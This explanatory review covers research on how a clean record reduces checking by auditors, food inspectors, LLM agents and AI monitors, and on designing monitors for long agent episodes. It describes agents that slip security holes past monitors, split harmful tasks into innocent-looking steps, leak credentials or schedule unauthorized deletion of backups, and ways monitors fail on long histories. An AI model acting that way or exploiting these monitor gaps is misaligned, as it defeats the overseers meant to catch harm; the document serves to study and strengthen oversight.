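In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave models descriptions of an actor's moral history. In one example, the model plays a character named Alex who has accidentally received €30 and must decide whether to return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes something good, neutral or bad that Alex did in an unrelated situation. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each choice.

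Across eight small open-weight models, good histories generally made the models more likely to choose the moral action, while bad histories had less effect. The difference in the probability of choosing the moral action between a good and a bad history ranged from 0.1 percentage points for OLMo 2 1B to 15.4 for Gemma 2 9B, and was statistically significant in five models. Describing more good deeds, up to three, generally increased the effect.

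When the researchers attributed the history to a different person, its effect shrank in four models, so those models partly connected the deeds with the actor. But another person's history still shifted the choices of three models. Reading about good behavior may therefore lead some models to choose a good action regardless of who behaved well.

These results have limited bearing on judges, because the models were choosing Alex's next action, not assessing something Alex had already done. A model that expects good people to keep behaving well might interpret an ambiguous act by such a person as innocent. But expectations don't always match blame, as with the volunteer in Protzko and Schooler's experiment.

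### Checking a reliable teammate

The clearest evidence that models check less after a clean record comes from a game. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), four agents each solved one part of a password. Three were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. An agent could pay a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that submitted a wrong password was killed, but if no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated one at random.

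Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games, in which the scripted teammate had always been right, with copies of the same model that had no memory of them:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
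| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

In another version, the scripted teammate failed twice after three reliable games. Opus 4.6 then made 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 4.6 made 2.9, so their vigilance partly returned. Two failures in a row kept the Claude models suspicious of the teammate for longer than two failures far apart did.

But trust in that particular teammate can't explain the whole decline. Chen's averages imply that Opus 4.6's checks of the scripted teammate fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, and that its checks of the other agents also fell, from about 3.7 to 1.2. The agents may have learned that everyone was reliable or that errors were rare. They could also finish games faster once they knew how to coordinate, leaving fewer rounds for checking.

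Checking less was often a good choice in this game. The models that checked less decided faster and earned more, while the agents that kept checking mostly died because nobody submitted a password. The game measured how often models checked, not how severely they would judge a violation they found.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with stated costs and rules for how a partner might fail, and calculated when checking was worth its cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. The other models often bought unnecessary checks. Of 32 scenarios where no check was worth its cost, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a check in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29.

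These models did take the partner's record into account. Chu and Huang also created 36 pairs of situations in which a different history, or different rules about the partner, might call for a different choice. Gemini and Sonnet changed or kept their choices as expected in every pair, but sometimes chose too much protection in both situations. In one pair, they chose a stricter contract than necessary after the partner had succeeded and an even stricter one after it had failed, which shows that a model can relax after good work and still be more cautious than the evidence warrants.

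## What have auditors and inspectors done about clients with clean records?

Auditors often return to the same client year after year and usually find nothing seriously wrong, which could make their next check less thorough. Audit standard-setters have long responded to this risk with rules about the attitude auditors should take and the checks they can't skip. In studies of factory and restaurant inspections, inspectors reported about 4% to 15% fewer violations at places they already knew, which suggests that the risk is real. But these studies measure familiarity with a place, which may not have had a clean record.

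### Professional skepticism

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they contain material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. The auditor can't check every transaction, so the aim is "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not a guarantee.

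The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) explains that a company's management and board are mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must still plan the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that fraud hasn't materially distorted the statements.

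Auditors must exercise professional skepticism, which the IAASB (2025) defines as having a questioning mind, staying alert to signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. It doesn't mean assuming the client is dishonest. When the board last revised its fraud standard, some respondents wanted the standard to call for a "suspicious mindset". The board refused because it didn't want to blur the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic investigation.

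A clean record makes it harder for auditors to stay skeptical, although it may be weak evidence of honesty. Managers are often in the best position to commit fraud, and those who have learned what the auditors check can hide it elsewhere.

### The dispute over past honesty

The previous fraud standard, ISA 240, required auditors to remain skeptical "notwithstanding the auditor's past experience of the honesty and integrity" of the client's management and board. The revised standard, *ISA 240 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2025), keeps the duty to remain skeptical but drops this phrase.

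The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that some respondents to the draft wanted the phrase back because it explicitly reminded auditors to set aside what they already believed about the client. The board accepted that this had been the phrase's purpose, but it wanted auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes" and thought that mentioning past experience might draw attention away from the circumstances of the current audit.

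The board doesn't cite any test of the two wordings in explaining its decision, and either side could be right. A reminder to ignore a client's good record also brings that record to mind. But an auditor who has worked with the same managers for eight years will remember them whatever the standard says, and may need the reminder. Warnings to disregard earlier scores had mixed results with language-model judges. An experiment could settle the question for auditors by giving them all the same files from a long-standing client, but showing half of the auditors the old wording and half the new.

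The board also removed a sentence that allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms worried that removing it would seem to expand their duty to check whether documents were authentic. Regulators thought the board should also remove the same principle from ISA 200, the standard on the overall conduct of an audit. The principle remains there for now, and auditors still don't have to design checks specifically to look for forged documents.

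Other parts of the revised standard depend less on the auditor's state of mind and set a minimum level of checking for every client. Auditors must design their checks without favoring evidence that supports management's account or excluding evidence that contradicts it. They must always treat the possibility that managers could override the company's controls, for example by entering false sales in the accounts, as a significant risk, and must test accounting entries for signs of this. They must also presume that a company might fraudulently misstate its revenue, and can drop that presumption only in limited circumstances.

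The standard also limits when an auditor can set aside suspected fraud. The auditor may do so only after learning enough about the case to know that it is clearly inconsequential, and a manager's good reputation isn't enough to justify setting it aside.

The revised standard applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, its first audit under the new rules will cover 2027, unless the auditor adopts them early. Countries adopt the standard separately, and Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has already issued a version consistent with it.

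### Factory auditors who return

Brands often hire auditing firms to check their suppliers' factories for violations such as child labor, excessive working hours and blocked emergency exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits, conducted by one large firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had audited the factory before.

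Compared with a factory's first audit, its second found about 0.9 fewer violations and its fourth about 2.8 fewer. Short and colleagues separated this improvement from leniency by comparing each factory with itself and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. The 4% is therefore the estimated difference between a returning team and a new one at the same factory after the same number of audits. The auditing firm chose its teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories it expected to be better.

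This method may miss part of the effect of a good record. A new team might read a factory's favorable earlier reports and check less carefully. The analysis would count the resulting drop in recorded violations as improvement by the factory, because a returning team that had seen the same reports would relax too. The method therefore measures only the additional effect of having been there in person.

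Short and colleagues can't tell exactly why returning teams reported less. Auditors may keep checking what they checked last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. The factory may also have learned what a particular auditor cares about. Who paid for the audit had a larger effect than familiarity. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

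### New inspectors at old restaurants

The difference was larger in Florida, where state inspectors visit restaurants unannounced. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers 426,831 inspections of about 61,000 restaurants. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before.

The order of the visits helps rule out improvement as the explanation. Recorded violations dropped sharply when an inspector returned for a second visit, then jumped when a different inspector took over. If the restaurant had become cleaner, the new inspector should have found fewer violations too.

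But restaurants might improve only in the ways their current inspector notices. If one inspector always checks the refrigerator temperature and ignores the storeroom, the staff have good reason to concentrate on the refrigerator. A new inspector who looks in the storeroom will find more violations, even if the first inspector has not become less attentive.

Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was about each type of violation and allowed for the restaurant's response to the previous inspector's priorities, so that they could separate these effects from a loss of attention. A new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this gap mainly to inspectors being more attentive on a first visit.

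Jin and Lee consider bribery an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so restaurants had little to gain from bribing an inspector. Restaurants willing to offer a bribe could also have tried on the first visit. The agency did not appear to be sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants either, since the gap remained when Jin and Lee adjusted for how it assigned inspectors.

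Most of the decline came at the inspector's first return, and changes on later visits were small and statistically insignificant. This pattern seems to fit an inspector already knowing the kitchen's weak points better than it fits trust building gradually over a long record. The average inspection found 7.9 violations, so most returning inspectors had little reason to think the restaurant was spotless.

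*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examines inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Its estimates imply that an inspector who had visited a business before cited about 11% fewer violations there but took about 8% longer. Checking fewer places on a return visit could be a sensible way to save time, but the longer visits cast doubt on whether inspectors do save time. The extra time might have gone on conversation or on following up old problems.

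These studies can't measure catch rates because the true number of violations is unknown. The researchers generally assume that inspectors cite only real violations, since they need evidence for each one. Even so, a new inspector might cite trivial faults that a returning inspector sensibly lets pass. Ibanez and Toffel's results suggest that this isn't the only reason returning inspectors cite fewer violations, since they also cited about 11% fewer critical violations, the kind that contribute most directly to foodborne illness.

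### The previous visit and the time of day

An inspector's vigilance also depends on what happened earlier in the schedule. Ibanez and Toffel examined 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors and estimated how the number of violations cited changed with several circumstances:

| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each additional violation at the previous business visited | 1.7% more |
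| Previous business had at least two more violations than at its last inspection | 8% more |
| Previous business had at least two fewer violations than at its last inspection | No clear change |
| Each hour already spent inspecting that day | 3.7% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5% fewer |

Improvement at the inspected site is easier to rule out here because the previous visit was to a different business. The analysis also compares visits by the same inspector to the same business, so differences between strict and lenient inspectors, or between clean and dirty kitchens, can't explain the results. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel explain that inspectors had limited choice over the order of their visits, which depended on due dates and location. A local problem, such as a power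 cut, could still explain the results if it raised violations at several neighboring businesses at once.

The previous business an inspector visited had about two violations on average. If it had none, the inspector would cite about 3.5% fewer violations at the next business than after an average visit, even though one business's good conduct is almost no evidence of how the next one behaves. This resembles the low-prevalence effect more than credit for a business's own record.

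Tiredness doesn't seem to explain this effect either. The last visit of one day affected the first visit of the next working day about as much as one visit affected the next on the same day, so the inspector's expectations apparently lasted overnight. The effect of time spent inspecting does look like fatigue, because inspections also got about 3% shorter for each hour already worked.

When an inspection was likely to run late, inspectors cited 6% fewer minor violations but did not clearly cite fewer critical ones. Inspectors may have cut the less important checks first. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations overall if agencies removed the time-of-day effects and doubled the extra scrutiny that follows a bad inspection.

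### The case for and against rotation

If familiarity makes inspectors miss things, one remedy is to send a different inspector. Short and colleagues recommend that brands require auditing firms to rotate their staff. They note that most earlier calls for rotation concerned financial auditors and proposed replacing the whole firm instead of the individual auditor. Some rules outside financial auditing already require a change of firm. California's greenhouse-gas regulation, for example, requires companies to switch emissions-verification firms every six years.

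The argument against rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the client. A financial auditor has to understand how a company earns its money, which estimates in its accounts are uncertain and which managers can change the books. Someone who has learned this over several years may notice an odd transaction that would look normal to a newcomer. The factory and restaurant studies can't show how much this knowledge matters, because their inspectors mostly check for the same kinds of violation everywhere. Rotation could therefore work well for restaurant inspections but weaken bank audits.

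Those studies also show that experience in the job is valuable. Short and colleagues found that factory audit teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had worked at the firm for longer, though each additional year added less. Their estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. That difference is several times the 4% drop in reported violations from sending back someone who knows the factory. It is therefore better to move experienced auditors between clients than to replace a returning veteran with a beginner just to get a fresh view.

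Rotation may also make audits slower. Several managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that returning auditors could work faster because they knew the site and staff. A returning team would need to be only about 5% faster for the firm to fit in enough extra audits to find as many violations in total as it would with new teams. But a missing first-aid kit and a locked fire exit each add one to that total, so a buyer worried about disasters might still prefer a new team. Ibanez and Toffel also found that return visits were longer, which suggests that returning teams may not save time.

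If attention falls mainly after the first visit, as it did in Florida, changing auditors every six years would provide a fresh look at only one annual audit in six. Changing them more often would provide a fresh look at more audits, but more audits would also be done by people still learning about the client. Jin and Lee's simulations suggest that agencies can improve inspections by rotating inspectors and by training them to apply the same criteria, so that restaurants can't cater to one inspector's habits.

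After rotation, a new auditor may not be friends with the client's managers but can still read ten years of favorable reports and conclude that there is little to find.

### Surprise checks, a second reviewer and a final look back

Auditors have other safeguards that don't require them to give up what they know about a client. ISA 240 requires them to make some of their checks unpredictable. They can vary what they examine, when, and how much. An auditor who normally looks only at large December transactions might also test some small ones from May, or visit a warehouse the team has always skipped. The revised standard puts this requirement under its own heading, and the IAASB confirmed that it applies both to the auditor's overall approach and to checks on particular accounts. Auditors still decide how much unpredictability to include.

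Random checks are especially useful against someone who has built a good record while learning the auditor's habits. Suppose a manager hides a fraud in 40 small transactions, and the auditor picks 5% of small transactions at random. The chance of examining at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%, however trustworthy the manager seems. If the manager needs only one transaction, the chance is 5%. Random checks are much better at exposing repeated fraud than a single damaging act, and they work only if the auditor can recognize a false transaction.

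Unannounced visits alone may not help much. In Short and colleagues' data, unannounced factory audits found only about 0.2 more violations than audits with several weeks' notice, a difference that could be due to chance. In Florida, inspectors reported fewer violations on return visits to restaurants, even though the visits were unannounced. A surprise visit can stop a restaurant from cleaning up beforehand, but the inspector may still skip a storeroom that was fine last time.

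A second reviewer can help auditors stay vigilant with clients who have clean records. For audits of listed companies, international standards require an engagement quality reviewer. This is an experienced person outside the audit team who evaluates the team's most important judgments before the auditor issues the report. The reviewer has usually had less contact with the client's managers, and so has less reason to give them the benefit of the doubt. But the reviewer works largely from the team's files, and won't see a suspicious contract that the team never asked for. The reviewer also sees the team's conclusion, which could sway their own. The check would be more independent if the reviewer examined some of the evidence before reading that conclusion.

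The revised standard also requires a final review, called a stand-back. Before finishing, the auditor must reconsider whether the original assessment of fraud risks still holds and whether there is enough suitable evidence to address those risks. The board left this requirement out of its draft because other standards already contained similar ones. Respondents were divided, and some argued that fraud needed its own review to keep auditors alert to warning signs. The board then added the requirement, partly because fraud can affect the financial statements as a whole.

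Reviewing managers' decisions together can reveal a pattern that separate checks miss. Suppose managers make five accounting estimates, each of which raises profit by 1%. The auditor might reasonably accept each one because it falls within the range of honest disagreement. But all five raise profit, by 5% in total, which suggests bias. The IAASB's revised standard on whether a company can stay in business similarly requires auditors to consider whether decisions that are reasonable individually may indicate bias when taken together.

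The same people who accepted each explanation also carry out the final stand-back review, so if they have come to trust the managers, they may review the evidence with the same trust. The stand-back also can't recover evidence that nobody collected, unless the auditor notices the gap and reopens the work. Most of the first audits under the revised standard won't finish until 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can measure whether the requirement helps auditors catch more fraud.

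## How can the effect of a record be tested apart from length, rarity and fatigue?

Inspectors report fewer violations when they return to a restaurant, but nobody knows how many violations there really were. An experiment can plant a violation, so the right answer is known. But most experiments have changed the actor's record together with something else. In Anthropic's test, people who saw the dangerous command late had also been working longer. Tests that padded attacks with harmless work lengthened both the transcript and the agent's clean record. An experiment could vary the record alone, and nearly the same experiment would work on people and on language models.

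### One transcript, three names

Suppose engineers review 400 tool calls from two coding agents, A and B, that are repairing the same payment service. The two agents' calls are mixed together. A's calls are all harmless. B commits eight minor violations, such as editing a file outside the project folder, and the software points out each one afterwards so that every reviewer knows B's record. Call 401 then sends the database credentials to an outside address.

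The software picks at random whose name each reviewer sees on call 401. A third see A's, a third see B's, and a third see the name of C, an agent they know nothing about. The reviewers have all read the same 400 calls, 2% of which were violations. If the software shows one call every nine seconds, they have also all been working for an hour. Length, rarity and fatigue therefore can't explain a difference between the groups. Without the fixed pace, people who approve everything quickly would reach call 401 sooner and less tired.

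C's name might attract attention just because it is new. To prevent this, several other agents should each make one harmless call earlier in the session.

Testing the effect of length requires another group of reviewers. They first check 350 calls on an unrelated project, including seven minor violations, and then only 50 calls on the payment service, including one minor violation. Call 401, the leak, again carries C's name. By then these reviewers have worked as long as the others and seen violations equally often, but the transcript that contains the leak is much shorter. The leak has to come from C in this comparison because, if it came from A, a longer transcript would also mean a longer clean record.

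A last group sees call 401 with a description of the task and no history. The other groups should get the same description, because reviewers can't recognize a forbidden upload without knowing what the user allowed.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| A's leak against B's | The whole effect of the record, good or bad |
| A's leak against C's | Trust in the agent with the clean record |
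| B's leak against C's | Suspicion of the agent with earlier violations |
| C's leak after 400 calls against 50 calls | The length of the transcript |
| Any leak against the leak with no history | Nothing by itself, but the no-history group shows how hard the leak is to recognize |

### Why B's violations could mislead

A simpler experiment would show one group a clean transcript and another group a transcript with earlier violations. If the second group caught more leaks, it might be because they distrusted that agent, or because the violations reminded them to watch for trouble from anyone. In the experiment with A, B and C, every group gets the same reminder.

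C also serves as a neutral reference. Without it, a gap between A and B could mean either that the clean record made reviewers relax or that B's violations put them on guard. La Cava and Tagarelli likewise measured the effects of good and bad histories against a neutral one. Their design is the closest precedent for this experiment, although they tested a model's own choices.

When the agents are mixed, reviewers never experience a clean hour, and A may look especially trustworthy next to B. Another group could therefore read the same transcript with harmless calls in place of B's eight violations, followed by C's leak. If this group missed C's leak more often than the group that saw B's violations, the cause would be the rarity of violations or the missing reminder, since C has no record in either case.

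Trusting A more than B is often reasonable, so reviewers who treat them differently haven't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers could plant violations at random, regardless of which agent is working, and tell half of the reviewers this in advance. For those reviewers, the record would not be evidence of who made a bad call, so any remaining leniency toward A would be an error.

### What to record

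The software should hide each full command until the reviewer opens it, and log whether they opened it and for how long. For a model that can use tools, the log would record whether it opened the relevant file. A model that receives the whole transcript at once doesn't choose what to open, so its misses can't be separated by whether it opened the evidence.

The reviewer then flags the call or lets it run. After the session, the researchers show call 401 to every reviewer, including those who missed the leak, and ask how serious it was and whether the agent should keep working. If only reviewers who flagged the leak rated it, the groups would no longer be comparable, because a group that flagged only the most obvious leaks would seem to judge leaks more severely.

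Some reviewers must get a harmless call 401, or the experiment can't measure false alarms. The harmless call should look almost the same as the leak. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built training data for a monitor by pairing every unsafe episode with a safe one that had the same goal and opening steps but differed in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. In the harmless version of call 401, the agent could send the same credentials to the company's own password store, as the user had asked.

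A lower catch rate alone can't show whether reviewers raised their threshold or lost sensitivity. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% and false alarms fall from 3% to 0.5%, sensitivity (d′) stays at about 0.93, so only the threshold has changed. If false alarms stay at 3%, d′ falls to about 0.24.

A rising catch rate can also be misleading. *Paranoid Monitors* tested monitors on long transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones. A monitor like this could catch many violations by flagging nearly everything.

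### How many reviewers?

An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Testing at the 5% level means that it has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a formula for the number needed in each group when comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

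The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's test, the experiment needs

n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103

leaks per group. Each person should see only one leak, because catching it would put them on guard, so this means 103 people per group. If 10% of them are likely to drop out, the researchers should recruit 115.

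| Change to detect | Final calls needed per group |
|---|---|
| Catch rate from 17% to 5% | 103 |
| Catch rate from 17% to 11% | about 520 |
| Catch rate from 90% to 85% | 683 |
| False-alarm rate from 3% to 0.5% | about 430 |

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) give a slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*. With it, the first and third figures are 106 and 686. They also note that halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. The increase from 103 to 520 is a little more than fourfold because results also vary more when the second rate is 11% instead of 5%.

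The figure for false alarms is rough. Gan advises against relying on the formula when a group is expected to produce fewer than five of the events being counted, and 430 harmless calls at a rate of 0.5% would produce about two false alarms. Each reviewer could judge several harmless uploads during the hour, which would reduce the number of people needed. But some people flag more than others, so five answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of five people.

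The researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance. With three independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% if the record has no effect. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, illustrates the problem with a published ranking of nine language models, in which three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

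### Running it on language models

A language model can start each check with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can show it the same transcript three times, changing only whether the last call carries A's, B's or C's name. Comparing the three verdicts on each transcript removes much of the noise that arises because some leaks are harder to spot than others.

Suppose a monitor reads 300 transcripts, each under both A's name and B's, and catches 90% of the leaks under B's name but 83% under A's. It catches 30 leaks only under B's name and 10 only under A's. McNemar's test, which uses only these 40 changed verdicts, gives p = 0.003. Treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated gives p = 0.016. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired tests. If the name changed the verdict on 10% of transcripts, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take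 about 310 transcripts read under both names, or 683 per group if each name had its own transcripts.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, but running one transcript 700 times gives a precise estimate only for that transcript. If its leak happens to be unusually easy to spot, it will be easier to spot in every run.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that language models express, recalls a formula from survey research for this problem, the design effect:

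design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per transcript, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one transcript are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Ten runs on each of 70 transcripts give 700 verdicts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so those verdicts are equivalent to only about 127 independent ones, too few for the comparison that needs 683. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 70.

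Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed. Repeated runs help a little if researchers average them for each item before comparing items. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions.

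Researchers also need to know how often a verdict changes when the same prompt is run again. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this by running identical prompts three times. They then reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, and up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the rate in the identical runs. A detail as trivial as an agent's name could also affect verdicts, so the record experiment should swap the names of A and B, along with their records, in half of the transcripts.

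Weng and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, using disagreement between strict and lenient human labels to identify the ambiguous ones. The same split would help here because a good record should matter more for ambiguous acts than for blatant ones.

### Deciding when the harm begins

To measure the catch rate for the leak, researchers need the monitor to identify each call it flags and to keep reading after flagging an earlier one. A verdict on the whole transcript isn't enough, because B's eight violations could lead a monitor to call the transcript unsafe even if it never noticed call 401. *HINTBench* (2026) labels every risky step in an episode by type, so researchers can score each violation separately.

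The experiment has an advantage because the researchers know exactly where they put the leak, whereas in more realistic episodes the harm may develop over many steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent that drafts a fake email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects people's passwords, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. The paper counts the monitor's first flag as timely if it comes between messages 25 and 68, too early if it comes before, and too late if it comes after.

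This scoring greatly changed the results for attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action. It flagged 94% of the attacks, but its first flag was timely in only 43%. Another monitor judged the intent of all the requests together. It flagged 96% of the attacks, and its first flag was timely in 17%. Both were limited to false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations. Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps, so many were probably responses to real warning signs.

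Whether an early flag is a success depends on what researchers want to measure. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long episodes. A monitor that stopped every agent at its first step would score 100% on that measure, but it would also stop every harmless episode.

Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe episode: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Suppose an agent writes a script to delete the company's backups, schedules it for midnight without permission, and goes on working. Writing the script is the first sign, scheduling it is the violation, and an overseer can prevent the harm until midnight. In the credential leak, the call that breaks the rules is also the last chance to prevent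 the harm, so a flag one call later helps the investigation but doesn't stop the leak.

Placing these marks takes judgment. Knowing how an episode ends can make an earlier step look more suspicious than it was, so *CORA* (2026) labels each step using only the evidence available at that point. For long transcripts, *OpenClawBench* (2026) uses a procedure that proposes steps where trouble may have started, which annotators then confirm or reject. Labels can still be imprecise. Pramod and colleagues used language models to mark where the harm began, and two models that labeled the same 40 transcripts chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. A difference of one message matters little for the split-up requests, where the period for a timely flag was typically ten messages long, but much more for attacks hidden in a tool's output, where it was typically two.

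## How should the monitoring of a long agent episode be designed?

The company needs a monitor that evaluates call 401 before it runs, because a flag even one call later would be too late to stop the credential leak. The monitor's designers must first decide whether to show it the 400 harmless calls as well. They must then decide which calls a person should review, because nobody can read all of them carefully.

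### With or without the history

A stateless monitor can't become more lenient because of an agent's history of good behavior, since it has no access to that history. But it can't detect harm spread over multiple steps, such as 40 exports of 50 customer records each, and it often lacks the context to interpret an ambiguous act.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of context helping a monitor and one of context misleading it. A monitor given only an agent's commands failed to detect that the agent was secretly copying a user's pictures into an upload folder, but it detected the harm when also given the task and the agent's reasoning. In the other case, the agent's reasoning led the monitor to classify an attempt to overload a computer's processor as a legitimate test, while a monitor given only the commands flagged it.

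*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in systems where several agents work together. Both monitors used the same small OpenAI model, which scored each message and tool call from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness and blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more. One monitor received only the current action, while the other also received everything the same agent had done before.

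In one test, several agents fixed bugs in a shared code base while one of them also tried to add a security hole. That agent succeeded in 72% of runs with no monitor, and in 12% with a monitor, whether or not the monitor saw the history. Seeing the history therefore made no noticeable difference, although the true rate for each monitor could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Each agent had at most 100 turns, so the result may not hold for much longer records.

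In another test, two agents each made a change that looked harmless, and only together did the changes create a security hole. The agents succeeded in 30% of runs with no monitor, 30% with the stateless monitor and 34% with the history-aware one. A history helps only if it contains all the steps that lead to the harm, and the history-aware monitor kept a separate log for each agent, so neither log contained both changes.

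The stateless monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, and completed about as many tasks as before. A higher threshold removed these false alarms, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of runs instead of 12%. Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the monitors, so the results probably overstate how well both designs work.

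Designers can also give a monitor part of the history. When Anthropic designed Claude Code's monitor, the version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so the company added the user's messages. The history is useful to a monitor mostly for showing what the user has allowed and which earlier actions could combine with the current one to cause harm, and much less for showing that hundreds of other calls were fine.

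Designers can also let an agent's history raise suspicion but not lower it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to detect misuse split across many user accounts. It scores each request for suspiciousness, groups similar requests and adds up the highest scores in each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the suspicious requests together. This monitor caught more of the attacks, and caught them earlier, than one that read each transcript separately, although its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

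Only the highest scores count, so further harmless work cannot lower the total. The same rule could apply within one long episode, but designers would have to account for the episode's length when setting the threshold, because harmless calls that look suspicious would accumulate.

### Ledgers and summaries

A monitor that needs the history can read a summary instead of the raw transcript. *Paranoid Monitors* found that long transcripts made monitors suspicious of harmless agents, and it tested a remedy called a ledger. One model reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts, such as which payments the agent made and which ones the user had authorized. Another model reads only this list and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

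The researchers measured the gap between the average scores for malicious and harmless transcripts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens without a ledger, the gap was close to zero. With a ledger, it was above 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

The ledger worked less well when an agent split one large forbidden transfer into several small ones. The neutral wording of the list sometimes hid what was wrong with the pattern. The weakest of the seven models tested also gained little from the ledger on the more complex violations.

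The comparison favors the ledger because the researchers gave the model that compiled it separate instructions for each of the four kinds of violation, while they told the ordinary monitor only to look for concerning behavior. A company would have to anticipate the right kinds of violation to get the same benefit. The model that compiles the ledger still has to read the long transcript, and the model that reviews the ledger can't judge a fact that was left out.

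Software can build the ledger as the agent works, which avoids that long reading. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a system that adds each event to a permanent log and keeps a current account of the state of the work. Language models answered monitoring questions with 85% to 87% accuracy from this account and 48% from the raw log, and they read about 14 to 15 times fewer tokens when they used the account. But the models had to read the raw log in a single pass with a limited budget, and answering questions about an episode is a different task from catching a violation in it.

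Tian and colleagues tested two-layer summaries, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then combines the summaries into a report. Their monitors caught 77% of malicious tasks on average without the summaries, and adding them improved the results by up to 13%. However, most of the agents' runs ended within ten steps, so the study did not test long episodes. The measure also excludes false alarms.

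Unlike a list of facts, a summary can pass on the impression left by an agent's good record. "The agent continued to diagnose the payment service" would make call 401 sound routine, while "The agent sent a file containing credentials to an address it had not used before" would let the monitor judge the call. Ledgers and summaries should therefore keep addresses, amounts and file names, and leave out opinions about how the work is going.

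### Judge the act first, then reveal the history

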